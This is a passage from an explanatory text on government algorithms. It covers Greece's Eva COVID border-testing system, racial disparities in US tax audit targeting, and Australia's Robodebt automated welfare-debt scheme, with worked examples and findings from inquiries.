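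This is a trade-off between using information and gathering it, which statisticians call exploitation and exploration. The value of gathering information depends on how long it stays useful. Infection rates changed so fast that Eva's calculations included only how a test would improve the next day's decisions. Charts of the uncertainty in each group's rate helped the designers persuade sceptical officials that a group with few tests might have an undetected outbreak.

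### How much better was it?

Nobody ran a randomised trial of Eva. Its designers instead estimated how many infections other rules would have found, as Bastani, Drakopoulos and Gupta, in *Reinforcement Learning for Public Health*, describe. For each tested traveller i, let Y_i be 1 if the test was positive and 0 otherwise, p_i the chance that Eva would select the traveller, and q_i the chance under the other rule. The estimate for the other rule is

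Σ_i Y_i · q_i / p_i.

For example, suppose Eva tests 500 of 1,000 travellers from one country and finds five infections. A rule that tested 200 of them would find about 5 × 200/500 = 2 infections.

Random testing within each group largely solves the selective labels problem that affects the studies of judges, because the untested travellers should resemble the tested ones. Eva also assigned at least a few tests to every group. The table shows the results for August and September, with the same number of tests at each port.

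| Rule for choosing travellers | Infections found for every 100 that Eva found |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 54.1 (±8.7) |
| Cases per head in country of origin | 69.0 (±9.4) |
| Deaths per head in country of origin | 72.7 (±10.6) |
| Share of tests positive in country of origin | 79.7 (±9.3) |

Testing rules based on published statistics are a more demanding comparison for Eva than the random testing Greece had originally planned. Eva found 25% to 45% more infections than those rules would have. In October, when there were fewer tourists and Greece could test almost a third of them, this advantage shrank to between 9% and 15%, because targeting helps less when a larger share of travelers can be tested.

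Even in the peak season, Eva missed most infected travellers. Greece tested about 18% of arrivals, so random testing would have found roughly 18% of infections and Eva about a third. Exemplars in Global Health credits the system with slowing the spread of the virus, but the evaluation measured only infections found at the border, not infections prevented inside Greece.

Eva's speed explains only part of its advantage. Laboratory results took at most two days, while public data lagged by nine, so Greece had roughly a week's head start. But Eva averaged results over 14 days, so its estimates also responded gradually. If a country's rate jumped from 2 to 10 per 1,000 and Greece tested the same number of its travellers each day, the average would reach only about 4.9 after five days of new results. A shorter window would have reacted faster but produced more false alarms.

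Published figures also described the wrong people, because many countries mainly tested patients with symptoms, while Greece needed to know about people well enough to go on holiday. Bastani and colleagues conjecture that these travellers were younger, wealthier and more willing to take risks than the people in the official statistics. If so, that would explain why no rule based on those statistics seemed likely to match Eva.

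The comparison is weaker evidence on whether the software was better than human planners, because the alternative rules were simple formulas that did not use the results from the border. An epidemiologist with a daily table of those results might have noticed most of the same outbreaks. She could hardly have divided thousands of tests among 40 ports and some 170 countries of origin every night, so the software probably added something. Nobody knows how much of the gain came from the algorithm and how much from the data. The designers also evaluated their own system, although they published anonymised data and their code.

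### Why Eva could learn quickly

Each test gave Eva a fairly reliable result within two days. By contrast, the Colorado child protection score predicts an event up to two years away, and a court never learns how a jailed defendant would have behaved if released. Unlike the removal of a child, a laboratory result also doesn't depend on an official's opinion of the people involved. Eva also had the narrow goal of finding as many infected travellers as possible.

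The government could act on Eva's output immediately because it controlled the form, the tests and the border. The operation required 120 teams of nurses and doctors, 200 firefighters and police officers, and 32 laboratories. It also had senior political support. Karagianis (2021), in *How AI with MIT Roots Guided Greece's Covid Testing*, reports that Kimon Drakopoulos, who led Eva's development, offered his help in an unsolicited email to the prime minister and received a reply three hours later. An agency that needs a year to approve a new procedure would gain much less from daily estimates.

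A model trained once on old records would have kept sending tests to the previous month's outbreaks. The "zombie predictions" of some American pretrial risk scores are a documented example of the same decay, though a slower one. If a court starts texting defendants reminders of their hearings, fewer will miss court, but the old score will still rate them as if they had received no reminders.

A model built on old data can still work. The Colorado score still predicted harm to children about six years after the last records used to build it. How often an agency needs to refit a model depends on how fast the relevant conditions change.

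Refitting is also not enough if the agency collects data only on cases that already look risky. If Eva had tested only the highest-risk travellers, it would soon have had no recent results for other travellers, and daily updates would not have revealed a new outbreak among them. A housing inspectorate that visits only buildings with high risk scores has the same problem, however often it updates the scores. It needs to inspect some buildings that look safe, even though it will find nothing wrong in most of them.

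### Privacy and unequal treatment

The form had fields for names, contact details and recently visited countries, but not for health information. Chelioudakis (2020), in *ADM Systems in the COVID-19 Pandemic*, notes that under the privacy policy, personal data was to be destroyed after 23 days. Eva itself used records without names, but Bastani and colleagues acknowledge that this does not guarantee anonymity. If only one woman in her thirties arrived from the Maltese island of Gozo on a given day, anyone with the passenger list could work out her test result.

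*What if AI-powered passenger locator forms could help stop the spread* (Kritikos, 2020) questions whether travellers could meaningfully consent to a form they had to complete, and calls for formal assessments of the effects of such algorithms. Greece may also have collected more data than it needed, since age and gender never affected how travellers were grouped. However, the designers could not have known this in advance, and a later wave might have hit one age group much harder.

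Eva treated travellers differently according to where they came from, so a cautious person from a high-risk region was almost certain to be tested, while a reckless one from a low-risk region probably would not be. Hamsa Bastani, one of the designers, told WBUR that such algorithms can reduce bias because they compare beliefs about risky groups with actual outcomes. Her argument is stronger for Eva than for child protection, because Eva tested people at random within each group, so its estimates did not depend on whom officials suspected.

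Even accurate estimates do not justify every use a government might make of them, and closing a border is a much larger burden than a swab. Drakopoulos gave the example of finding 1 infection per 1,000 Germans and 100 per 1,000 Serbians, then considering whether to close the Serbian border. Travellers also had little chance to question the reasoning. Officials could see the estimates, but Chelioudakis found that the form's official website did not make clear how origin affected a person's assessment.

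### What happened after the emergency

Greece paused Eva on 1 November 2020, when it stopped non-essential travel. Drakopoulos expected to use it again the next season. But the country reopened in May 2021 with entry rules that applied regardless of the situation in the country of departure, according to Greek Travel Pages' *Greece Opens to Tourists* (2021). Visitors had to show proof of vaccination or a negative test, as The Batch's *Who Needs a Covid Test?* reports. One of the researchers told the publication that the authorities set Eva aside as vaccines and tests became more available.

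This was a reasonable decision, since Eva's main purpose was to ration tests. It also compares well with Dane County's decision to keep its risk score after a trial found no benefit. The arrival form outlasted the algorithm and remained compulsory until 15 March 2022, according to Lefkada Slow Guide (2022), though it also helped officials trace infected travellers' contacts.

Requiring travellers to show proof of vaccination or a negative test keeps many infected people at home, but the government doesn't learn how many there were or where they live. Greece lost this information when it switched to such a rule. It had been a by-product of Eva's random tests within each group.

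## Choosing whom to audit at the US tax agency

For tax year 2014, the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) audited Black taxpayers at an estimated three to five times the rate of other taxpayers, although it does not record anyone's race. Much of the gap arose because, when choosing among low-income workers, the IRS mainly used software that targeted wrongly claimed tax credits rather than all unpaid tax. Greece's border system avoided this problem because a laboratory test measured almost exactly what the government wanted to find.

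### How a proxy goes wrong

Suppose the value of auditing return i is V_i, but the agency cannot measure V_i and ranks returns by a measurable quantity M_i instead. If it has enough staff for K audits, it audits the K returns with the highest M. Let S_M be this group, and let S_V be the K returns with the highest V. The loss from using the proxy is

L = Σ_{i in S_V} V_i − Σ_{i in S_M} V_i.

When an agency selects returns to audit, a difference between M and V does harm only if it changes the ranking enough to move a case across the cutoff. If M were always half of V, for example, both would select the same returns and L would be zero. An agency that uses M to set an amount also needs the value of M to be accurate, which is why averaged income was such a damaging measure of debt in Australia's Robodebt scheme.

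In practice the agency has only a prediction of M. Let S_P be the K returns with the highest predicted M, and let V(S) be the total value of auditing the returns in a group S. The full loss is then

V(S_V) − V(S_P) = [V(S_V) − V(S_M)] + [V(S_M) − V(S_P)].

The first bracket is the proxy error L, and the second is the effect of predicting M imperfectly. A better model changes only the second bracket, and it can increase the full loss, because a poor predictor of M may happen to select returns with a higher V.

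Consider an agency that can audit two of these five invented returns.

| Taxpayer | Chance of an error | Unpaid tax if there is one | Expected unpaid tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care worker who claims a credit for a nephew | 90% | $1,000 | $900 |
| Cook who claims a credit for two children | 80% | $2,500 | $2,000 |
| Clerk with large charitable deductions | 60% | $500 | $300 |
| Self-employed builder | 50% | $12,000 | $6,000 |
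| Landlord with several partnerships | 30% | $30,000 | $9,000 |

If the agency ranks returns by the chance of any error, it audits the care worker and the cook and can expect to find $2,900. It can expect to find $15,000 by ranking returns by expected unpaid tax and auditing the landlord and the builder instead, but on average 1.2 of those two audits will find nothing wrong, compared with 0.3 under the first ranking. The designers of Senegal's audit score faced a similar choice between targeting irregularities and targeting money.

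Expected unpaid tax is also a proxy. A tax agency wants to deter evasion and avoid burdening honest people, and the last column measures neither.

### Richer and poorer taxpayers

*Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity* (Black, Elzayn and colleagues, 2022) tested this choice on real returns. It used about 72,000 audits from 2010 to 2014 in which the IRS had checked randomly sampled taxpayers almost line by line, and the random sampling avoids the selective labels problem. The researchers fitted models to three-quarters of the returns and used the rest to simulate auditing 0.644% of taxpayers, the average rate in those years. They counted a return as an error if it understated tax by more than $200.

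| Model and target | Unpaid tax found per year | Audits that found no error |
|---|---|---|
| Older linear method, chance of an error | $6.1 billion | 12.8% |
| Random forest, chance of an error | $3.1 billion | 3.5% |
| Random forest, expected unpaid tax | $10.2 billion | 23.3% |

The random forest, which combines many decision trees, was much better than the older method at avoiding pointless audits, but it found only half as much money. It chose mostly people with lower-middle and middle incomes, and nobody from the top fifth. When the same kind of model predicted dollar amounts instead, audits shifted towards people with high incomes and the amount found more than tripled. But the audits cost about $500 million, up from $80 million, and far more of them were of people who had made no significant error.

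The random audits showed that errors become more common as income rises, but a model that predicts errors can still rank high-income returns lower if their errors are harder to predict. Suppose half of low-income returns contain an error, and the records identify that half almost perfectly. The model scores those returns close to 100%. If 60% of high-income returns contain an error but nothing in the records distinguishes them from the rest, the model scores every high-income return at 60%. An agency that audits fewer than 1% of taxpayers, starting with the highest scores, never reaches the high-income returns.

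Black and colleagues also tried keeping the original target and adding a fairness rule, under which people with errors on their tax returns should face the same chance of an audit at every income level. This reduced the tax found from $3.1 billion to $0.7 billion. Changing the target moved audits towards the rich more effectively and raised more money than adding the rule did.

These simulations do not fully explain whom the IRS audited. The agency has used models to predict errors since the 1970s, but under the older method in the table, which resembles its historical approach, simulated audit rates rose with income. In 2014, the lowest earners were actually audited at a higher rate than everyone except people earning nearly $1 million. The agency's separate programs for checking tax credits are a more likely cause of that high rate.

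### Race and refundable credits

Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, examined about 148 million returns and 780,000 audits for tax year 2014. Because the IRS does not collect data on race, they first estimated the probability b that each taxpayer was Black from first name F, surname N and neighbourhood G. Bayes' rule gives

b / (1 − b) = [P(B) / P(not B)] · [P(F | B) / P(F | not B)] · [P(N | B) / P(N | not B)] · [P(G | B) / P(G | not B)],

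where B means that the taxpayer is Black. About 12% of Americans are Black, so the odds start at 0.12/0.88, or 0.136. If a man's first name is three times as common among Black people as among others, his surname twice as common and his neighbourhood five times as common, the odds rise to 4.1 and b is about 80%. The multiplication assumes that names and neighbourhoods are unrelated within each racial group, which is probably not quite true.

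Elzayn and colleagues then estimated the gap in audit rates in two ways. First, they counted this man as 0.8 of a Black taxpayer and 0.2 of a non-Black one, and compared the weighted audit rates of the two groups. This tends to understate the gap because it puts part of every uncertain case in the wrong group. Second, they fitted a straight line to audit rates as b rises from 0 to 1. This tends to overstate the gap because people with distinctively Black names and neighbourhoods may also have lower incomes or other traits that attract audits. They confirmed the direction of both errors with about 2.5 million taxpayers matched to North Carolina voter records, many of which state the voter's race.

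The true gap should therefore lie between the two estimates, 0.81 and 1.34 percentage points. The average audit rate was only 0.54%, so a gap of this size means that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of others. Results were similar for other years between 2010 and 2018, and when the researchers estimated race from neighbourhood alone.

Most of the gap arose among people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), a credit for workers on low and middle incomes. It is refundable, so the government pays out any amount that exceeds the tax a worker owes. In 2014 it was worth up to $6,143 for a family with three or more children. The IRS audits EITC claimants more often than most taxpayers, and Black taxpayers are more likely to claim the credit, but in the main analysis this explained about a fifth of the gap. More than two-thirds came from Black claimants being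 audited at a higher rate than other claimants. According to Rouse's *Who Gets Audited By The IRS?*, Black taxpayers made up 21% of EITC claimants but 43% of the claimants audited.

Deliberate discrimination is unlikely to explain the disparity, because software selected most of these returns without information on race. The IRS also audited Black claimants more often than non-Black claimants with similar amounts of unpaid tax, so differences in the amount owed don't fully explain the disparity.

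Elzayn and colleagues used the random audits to simulate other targets, keeping the share of EITC claimants audited at 1.45%. The table shows the resulting estimated audit rates. Two rankings use the true amounts, which no agency could know in advance, to separate the effect of the target from that of prediction errors.

| How returns are ranked | Black claimants audited | Other claimants audited |
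|---|---|---|
| Actual IRS selection | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| Predicted overclaimed credits | 2.84% | 1.09% |
| True overclaimed credits | 2.31% | 1.23% |
| Predicted total unpaid tax | 0.45% | 1.71% |
| True total unpaid tax | 0.74% | 1.63% |

The model that predicted overclaimed credits came close to reproducing the actual gap, while the model that predicted total unpaid tax reversed it. The IRS keeps the details of its selection secret, but public documents describe its main EITC program as a search for people who do not qualify for credits.

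Selecting audits by total tax owed finds different kinds of misreporting than selecting them by overclaimed credits. The EITC claimants who owe most are often business owners who hide so much income that they appear poor enough to qualify. For example, a builder who earns $120,000 and reports $20,000 may owe tens of thousands of dollars, but the wrongly claimed credit is only a small part of that. Ranking by overclaimed credits places him below a cook who claimed two children by mistake. The claimants who hid the most business income were disproportionately non-Black.

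Black claimants more often made mistakes about which children they could claim. In the random audits, about 27% of Black claimants' returns had a wrongly claimed dependant, compared with 16% of other claimants' returns. A child must normally live with the claimant for more than half the year, and someone who helps to raise an unmarried partner's child generally cannot claim that child. Such rules are harder to apply in some families than in others, and marriage rates are lower among Black Americans.

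Elzayn and colleagues found that the racial gap depended on which dollars the agency counted. They found no evidence that it came from ranking returns by the chance of an error instead of by dollars, which was the choice in the five-return example.

Prediction errors probably added to the gap caused by the choice of target. The gap was 1.96 percentage points under actual selection, but would have been 1.08 if the agency had ranked overclaimed credits perfectly. One possible reason is that the IRS checks claims against birth records, and the records of children claimed by Black taxpayers more often lack the father's name. The software may then fail to link a father to a child who lives with him.

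### Why the agency looked for credit errors

On average, the IRS spent $369.70 to audit an EITC claimant with substantial business income and $23.09 to audit any other EITC claimant. It does most of the cheaper audits by mail, asking for proof such as a school record showing where a child lives, and generally disallows the credit if it gets no answer.

Costs like these can change which audits look worthwhile. Suppose a postal audit in the five-return example costs $25 and an audit of the builder or the landlord costs $400. The expected return per dollar spent is then $80 for the cook's audit, $36 for the care worker's and $22.50 for the landlord's. An agency that ranks taxpayers by this measure would again audit the two low-income workers.

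Black and colleagues found the same thing when they simulated a fixed audit budget of $125 million. Ranking by expected return per dollar directed almost all audits to people with low incomes, because an audit in the top tenth of incomes could cost up to 41 times as much as the cheapest kind. These audits detected about $21 billion in unpaid tax, while audits chosen by expected unpaid tax alone detected only $2.2 billion before the money ran out. This is the best defence of the agency's choice, since an IRS with little money may collect more through cheap audits.

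But the costs leave out appeals and the burden on taxpayers, and they are low partly because of the agency's own rules. Black and colleagues cite a study in which up to 75% of postal EITC audits ended against the taxpayer because the letter was undeliverable or the taxpayer replied inadequately or not at all. Someone who has moved and never gets the letter may lose a credit they were entitled to, and the agency will record the audit as successful.

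The financial defence is also weaker among the EITC claimants that Elzayn and colleagues studied. Choosing audits by total unpaid tax would have raised the share of EITC audits involving substantial business income from 3% to 93%. It would also have raised the cost nearly tenfold, but the extra tax found would have greatly exceeded the extra cost. The IRS had too few examiners with the right training, so it would probably have had to audit fewer claimants at first.

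Managers also have reason to dislike audits that find nothing, which waste examiners' time and annoy honest taxpayers. *DO THE RICH GET THE MOST IRS AUDITS?*, an article by the campaign group FairTax, cites figures for 2024 in which 53% of audits of people with incomes above $10 million led to no change, compared with 10% of low-income audits. An agency that judged itself by the share of its audits that led to no change would avoid auditing the rich, even if the successful audits brought in a lot of money.

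Staff cuts had a similar effect. In *Tax Compliance*, a report by the US Government Accountability Office, IRS officials said that low-income audits are more automated and can continue with fewer staff. Between 2010 and 2016, the audit rate for people earning $1 million to $5 million fell from about 8% to 2.2%.

Politics also influenced whom the IRS audited. Elzayn and colleagues trace the high audit rate for the EITC to a 1997 deal in which House Republicans and the Clinton administration preserved the credit's funding in exchange for tougher enforcement. Federal law also requires agencies to measure improper payments, which makes mistaken credits unusually visible. The proxy was therefore partly a result of institutional pressures, which a new model would leave in place. However, Congress did not require the IRS to prioritize overclaimed credits over other unpaid tax.

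### What the IRS changed

The IRS responded in May 2023, when its commissioner, Daniel Werfel, told Senator Ron Wyden that the agency's initial findings supported the conclusion that it might be auditing Black taxpayers disproportionately. Werfel added that the agency was considering a broader target for its audits than EITC overclaims.

In a second letter that September, IRS (2023) promised to substantially reduce postal audits of the EITC and three other credits in the next fiscal year. The agency had also changed how its risk score used information about where children live, and it was testing two other ways of selecting EITC cases. Auditing fewer credit claims can narrow the racial gap in audit rates, measured in percentage points, even if the software ranks claimants as before. FairTax's figures suggest that EITC audits still made up nearly 38% of audits of individuals in 2024, close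 to the 40% or more that Elzayn and colleagues give for earlier years.

The agency then lost much of the staff it would need for more difficult audits. Its workforce shrank by 25% in 2025, according to the *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2025) from TIGTA, the inspector general that oversees the IRS. CBS News' *IRS audit revenue plunged following mass layoffs, Treasury watchdog finds* reports that audit revenue fell from $10 billion to $6.5 billion in fiscal 2025.

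So far, the cuts do not seem to have favored either the rich or the poor. The agency started 30% fewer audits of individuals in fiscal 2025, and 27% fewer of people with incomes above $400,000, according to Journal of Accountancy's *IRS enforcement activity fell despite record tax collections*. But the inspector general expects the effects to become clearer with time, and audits still fall mainly on the richest and the poorest, according to Hood's (2026) *IRS audits hit the richest — and the poorest*.

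The IRS also faces renewed pressure to look for credit errors. *IRS improper payments on tax credits increased last year* (Cohn, 2026) reports that the estimated share of refundable credits paid improperly rose from 21.9% in 2024 to 26.5%, or about $28.1 billion, in 2025.

The agency's leaders hope AI will make up for some of the lost staff. *Tax chief pushes 'AI-first IRS' to get more out of agency's workforce* (Heckman, 2026) reports that headcount has barely recovered despite more than 4,000 hires. Officials say AI could find better audit targets with fewer people, but The Accountant notes they have not published a comprehensive plan. The IRS is also testing an AI agent that would build potential fraud cases for a person to decide, according to Contestability's *The IRS says an AI agent will “build a case”* (2026).

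More capable software could well predict hidden business income better than the models in these studies, but the results would still depend on what the agency has it look for and whether enough examiners remain to pursue complicated cases. Cohn (2026) reports in *IRS's AI risk management needs to be improved* that the IRS has not yet assessed the risks of some of its hundreds of uses of AI.

### What a better target can fix

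Some American health systems used predicted cost to choose patients for extra care, and their case shows how much changing what an algorithm predicts can achieve. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied a commercial algorithm of this kind and found that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same risk score. Because Black patients had less access to care, less was spent on them at the same level of need.

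The algorithm could therefore predict cost accurately and still rank patients wrongly by need. Suppose two patients are equally ill, but one costs $7,000 a year and the other costs $4,000 because she cannot easily get to a clinic. The algorithm would rank the second patient lower because she already receives too little care.

Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing the disparity would raise the Black share of patients receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. When they stopped using future cost as the only target, the bias fell by 84%, according to Public Health Post's *Race and Algorithms*. As at the IRS, much of the improvement did not require collecting data on race for the score.

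This remedy works only if a better measure is available. Health systems had records of illness, and the IRS had its random audits, but some goals, such as deterrence, leave no such record. If a plumber reports all his income because his neighbour was audited, an audit of the plumber will not show the extra tax that the neighbour's audit brought in. A model trained on audit results will miss this benefit, however well it predicts those results. An agency can account for some of these goals by reserving audits for groups that the model rarely selects, but it has to use judgment to decide how many audits to reserve.

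People also adapt to a measure once an agency uses it. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in the 1970s that statistical relationships tend to break down when governments rely on them for control, a pattern now called Goodhart's law. Old data on M and V come from people who had little reason to manipulate M. If business owners learned that the IRS concentrated on receipts above $25,000, some would report $24,900. Returns just below $25,000 would then contain more evasion than before, and the model would direct examiners away from them.

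The IRS keeps its selection rules secret partly to make them harder to manipulate. Secrecy also makes a bad target harder for outsiders to notice, and Elzayn and colleagues needed special access to confidential records to study this one.

Random audits are another defence, because taxpayers cannot avoid them by changing how their returns look. They can also reveal new kinds of evasion that a model fitted to old cases would miss, much as Greece's tests of apparently safe travellers could reveal a new outbreak. But only about 2% of the returns audited for 2014 were chosen at random, and even these audits, which check returns line by line, miss some evasion by the richest taxpayers.

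## Robodebt, Australia's automated welfare debts

Between 2015 and 2019 the Australian government claimed debts from hundreds of thousands of current and former welfare recipients under a programme commonly known as Robodebt, using a calculation that its own lawyers had warned might be unlawful. Robodebt used a doubtful measure to set the debt itself, and people had to pay unless they could prove it wrong. The US tax agency also used a doubtful measure, but only to decide whom to audit, and it still had to carry out the audit.

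Most of the evidence comes from the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry led by former judge Catherine Holmes. The *Report* (2023) in Tasmanian Times reprints the overview of its findings, and the *Summary of the report* from the Attorney-General's Department covers the longer chapters.

### How averaging produced debts

Australian income support depends on what a person earns each fortnight. Someone who earns nothing for two weeks can receive the full payment even if they earned well earlier in the year. Recipients reported their earnings to the Department of Human Services, which paid the benefits. Employers told the tax office how much they had paid each worker over the year.

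Robodebt compared the two records. If they differed, the department wrote to the recipient and told them to explain the difference online. If the recipient did not reply, or could not explain it, the system divided the employer's figure evenly among the fortnights in the period the employer had given, which was often the whole financial year. It then recalculated the benefit as if the person had really earned that amount each fortnight. In symbols, the debt of someone who had reported correctly was

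D = Σ_t [B(y_t) − B(Y/26)],

where Y is the person's earnings for the year, y_t is what they earned in fortnight t, B is the benefit payable at a given income, and the sum covers only the fortnights in which they received benefit.

Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, loses her job, and receives a benefit for the other 13 fortnights. During those fortnights, she correctly reports that she is earning nothing. Her employer reports A$26,000 for the year, which the system averages to A$1,000 a fortnight. If the benefit is A$500 and falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100, someone earning A$1,000 would get only A$50. The system therefore calculates that the government overpaid her by A$450 in each of the 13 fortnights, or A$5,850 in total. A 10% penalty, which the department could add automatically, brings the bill to A$6,435, even though she owes nothing.

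If her employer had recorded that the job ended in December, the system would have averaged her pay over the right months and found no debt. But employers did not have to give dates more precise than the financial year. Averaging can also produce a false debt for someone who receives benefit all year. Under the same rules, a casual worker who earns nothing one fortnight and A$2,000 the next is entitled to A$500 and then to nothing. With averaged earnings, the calculated entitlement is A$50 for each fortnight, which creates a debt of A$400.

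The method works for people with steady pay, but few people on benefits have it. Peter Whiteford, who analysed the scheme for the Royal Commission, points out on Austaxpolicy that the method suits students especially badly because the academic year and the tax year do not coincide.

Human Services had compared its records with the tax office's for years, but had treated a difference only as a reason to look further. Officers reviewed about 20,000 files a year, choosing those with the largest differences and the strongest signs of overpayment. They checked the file, contacted the recipient and, if necessary, required the employer to provide detailed pay records. They seldom averaged income, and usually only when the recipient agreed that it had been regular.

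### How the proposal reached Cabinet

The idea came from the compliance branch of the Department of Human Services in 2014, when managers were under pressure to find savings. Lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare law, advised that debts calculated by averaging might not be consistent with the legislation, and its policy staff added that the amounts might be wrong. In Human Services' own analysis that year, just over 95% of averaged debts differed from the amounts officers had calculated by hand. That figure includes small differences, so it does not show how much money was at stake, but it was reason enough not to treat an average as proof of a debt.

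But the government had promised to reduce public debt, and in January 2015 the new social services minister, Scott Morrison, said he would be a "strong welfare cop on the beat". The next month, Human Services sent ministers a briefing that acknowledged the need to change the law. Morrison signed it on 20 February, agreeing that the two departments should work on the necessary changes.

By 3 March officials had drafted a Cabinet proposal that did not mention averaging and said no legislation was required. The version that went to Cabinet's Expenditure Review Committee on 25 March also said that the way the government assessed income would not change, and the committee approved it. A new law would have had to change people's entitlements retrospectively, and the Royal Commission thought it would certainly have met opposition in parliament.

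The plan was to review 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years. It accounted for most of the A$1.7 billion that the government expected to save over five years through a wider package. At the old rate of 20,000 files a year, officers would have needed 43 years to finish. The savings therefore depended on removing officers from most cases.

In pilots in mid-2015, about 60% of recipients did not respond, far above the rate assumed in the budget. Officials drafted a briefing on the results for the head of the department, then shelved it. A manual version of the programme began that July, and the online system followed a year later. By September 2016 the department was sending 20,000 letters a week, as many as the files it had once reviewed in a year.

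The letters were also hard to answer. Staff left out the compliance division's telephone number so that people would have to respond online. The reviews went back about five years, although the department's website had told people to keep payslips for only six months. Letters were sometimes sent to old addresses. Some people logged on and confirmed their employer's annual figure because it was correct, without any warning that the system would then average it. By 27 January 2017, 76% of people reviewed through the online system, or 99,404 people, had debts based on averaging.

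### Three years of warnings

Frontline staff noticed the problem early. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, raised concerns with her superiors in 2016 and wrote to the head of the department, Kathryn Campbell, in January 2017. By then newspapers were reporting many cases of people with demonstrably false debts, some of whom had first learned of the debts from debt collectors. The Australian Council of Social Service, which represents welfare organisations, had explained the flaw in averaging to the human services minister in December 2016.

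The government made some improvements to the system but defended its main features. The Royal Commission found that the minister, Alan Tudge, had used recipients' information in the media to discourage criticism, and called this an abuse of power.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who examines complaints about federal agencies, had a better chance to stop the scheme when he began an investigation in January 2017. Social Services gave him a new in-house opinion that supported averaging as a last resort, but withheld the contrary advice from 2014. When his office pressed for that advice, officials handed it over and falsely said that Human Services had since changed the process. The Ombudsman's report in April concluded that the system's rules reflected the law, and ministers and officials cited it against critics for the next two years.

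Appeals did not stop the averaging either. The Administrative Appeals Tribunal, where recipients could challenge a debt, repeatedly ruled that averaging alone could not prove one. Human Services accepted these rulings for the individuals concerned but kept averaging everyone else's income. It could have appealed to the tribunal's higher level, but a loss there would have been harder to ignore. The tribunal did not publish its first-level decisions, so other recipients with the same problem were unlikely to learn of them. Appeals that correct one debt at a time can't keep up with a department that sends 20,000 letters a week, unless the department changes its rule when it loses.

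In August 2018 an outside law firm told Social Services in a draft opinion that averaging income to calculate debts was not permissible. The department paid the bill and never asked for a final version. The following year two recipients, Madeleine Masterton and Deanna Amato, took the government to the Federal Court. Human Services recalculated Masterton's debt as zero, hoping to end the case without a ruling. But the litigation led the department to consult the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, who confirmed in September 2019 that averages alone could not establish a debt. The government stopped raising debts solely from averages that November and closed the programme in June 2020.

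### What it cost

The government refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off debts that the Royal Commission puts at A$1.751 billion. The government had expected the scheme and its extensions to save A$4.77 billion by 2022. According to the Attorney-General's Department, the estimated savings were A$406 million and the costs A$971 million, so the scheme lost about A$565 million.

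These figures leave out most of the harm. Two mothers told the Royal Commission that their sons had died by suicide after the department pursued them for debts. The Commission knew of another such death and was confident there had been more.

The government settled a class action in November 2020. Money magazine's *What you need to know about the Robodebt report* puts the compensation at A$112 million and reports that more than half of the recipients got less than A$300. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million, subject to court approval, after the recipients' lawyers argued that evidence uncovered since the first settlement justified a larger one.

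Holding individuals responsible took longer. The Royal Commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC), which at first declined to investigate. The NACC reopened the matter after an independent inspector found that the NACC's commissioner had mishandled a conflict of interest. Its report *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), published in March, found that two former officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell of Human Services had intentionally misled Social Services while the Cabinet proposal was being prepared, and Serena Wilson of Social Services had intentionally misled the Ombudsman.

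The commission did not refer either of them for prosecution because important admissions they had made to it could not be used in a criminal court. It found that the other four, including Morrison and Campbell, had not engaged in corrupt conduct. According to SBS's *Robodebt inquiry clears Scott Morrison but finds two others corrupt*, the commission attributed Morrison's failure to realise the advice was misleading to shortcomings in the departments.

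### Which causes needed software?

A simple formula helps to separate the causes. The number of people who receive a false debt is roughly

F = N · T · q · s,

where N is the number of letters the department sends each week, T is the number of weeks, q is the share of recipients for whom averaging shows a debt they do not owe, and s is the share of those people who fail to disprove it.

Nobody knows what share of the letters were sent in error. The department reported that about 80% of its letters in late 2016 had led to a debt, and critics called the remainder a 20% error rate. But this counts every averaged debt as correct, so the true rate could have been much higher. Suppose it was 50%, and 60% of recipients did not respond, as in the pilots. At 20,000 letters a week, the department would create 6,000 false debts a week. At the old pace of about 385 reviews a week, the same rule would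 create about 115.

Dividing a salary by 26 can give a false measure of fortnightly income, whether a person or software does it. Officers in the manual programme of 2015 relied on the same annual figures when a recipient did not respond. Software made the error harder to notice, because nobody had to look at a file that plainly showed a woman had lost her job in December.

Reversing the burden of proof, which determines s, did not require software either. A department can post a demand and treat silence as an admission, much as the US tax agency usually disallows a credit when a claimant does not answer its letter. Moving the process online made it harder for people who had no computer or could not use the website. But the main injustice was that the department asked recipients to find pay records that it had the legal power to get from employers.

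The increase in N is the cause most closely tied to automation. Under the old procedure, an officer's time was expensive, so the department reviewed only the most suspicious files. Suppose reviewing a weak case costs A$500 and recovers A$200 on average. The department would leave that case alone. If an automated letter costs A$5, the same case looks profitable, even if much of the A$200 comes from people who owe nothing. The calculation leaves out the work of finding old payslips because recipients do it for free.

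Inertia determined T, how long the scheme ran. If the government had stopped after ten weeks, it would have created 60,000 false debts in this example, compared with 312,000 after a year. The Royal Commission criticised the software's rigidity, and iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body* quotes its observation that the coded rules would stay in place until people changed them. People had several good opportunities to change them, but officials who had concealed the first legal advice had strong personal reasons not to let anyone act on the next advice.

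Ambition affected all four quantities. This was a principal-agent problem, since officials were too eager to please their ministers and served the public badly. Software that does what its operators want does not solve this problem, because the operators chose a rule they had been told was probably unlawful.

### Was it a failure of people or of automation?

One argument for blaming people and law is that the department's lawyers identified the legal flaw before anyone had built the system. Nataliya Ilyushina, a researcher quoted in RMIT's *Robodebt Royal Commission final report is handed down*, says that "it is not the machine that failed" but human judgment about what the machine could do. The software did what its designers intended. AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023) explains that people wrote its rules by hand, so its errors did not come from hidden patterns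 in old data.

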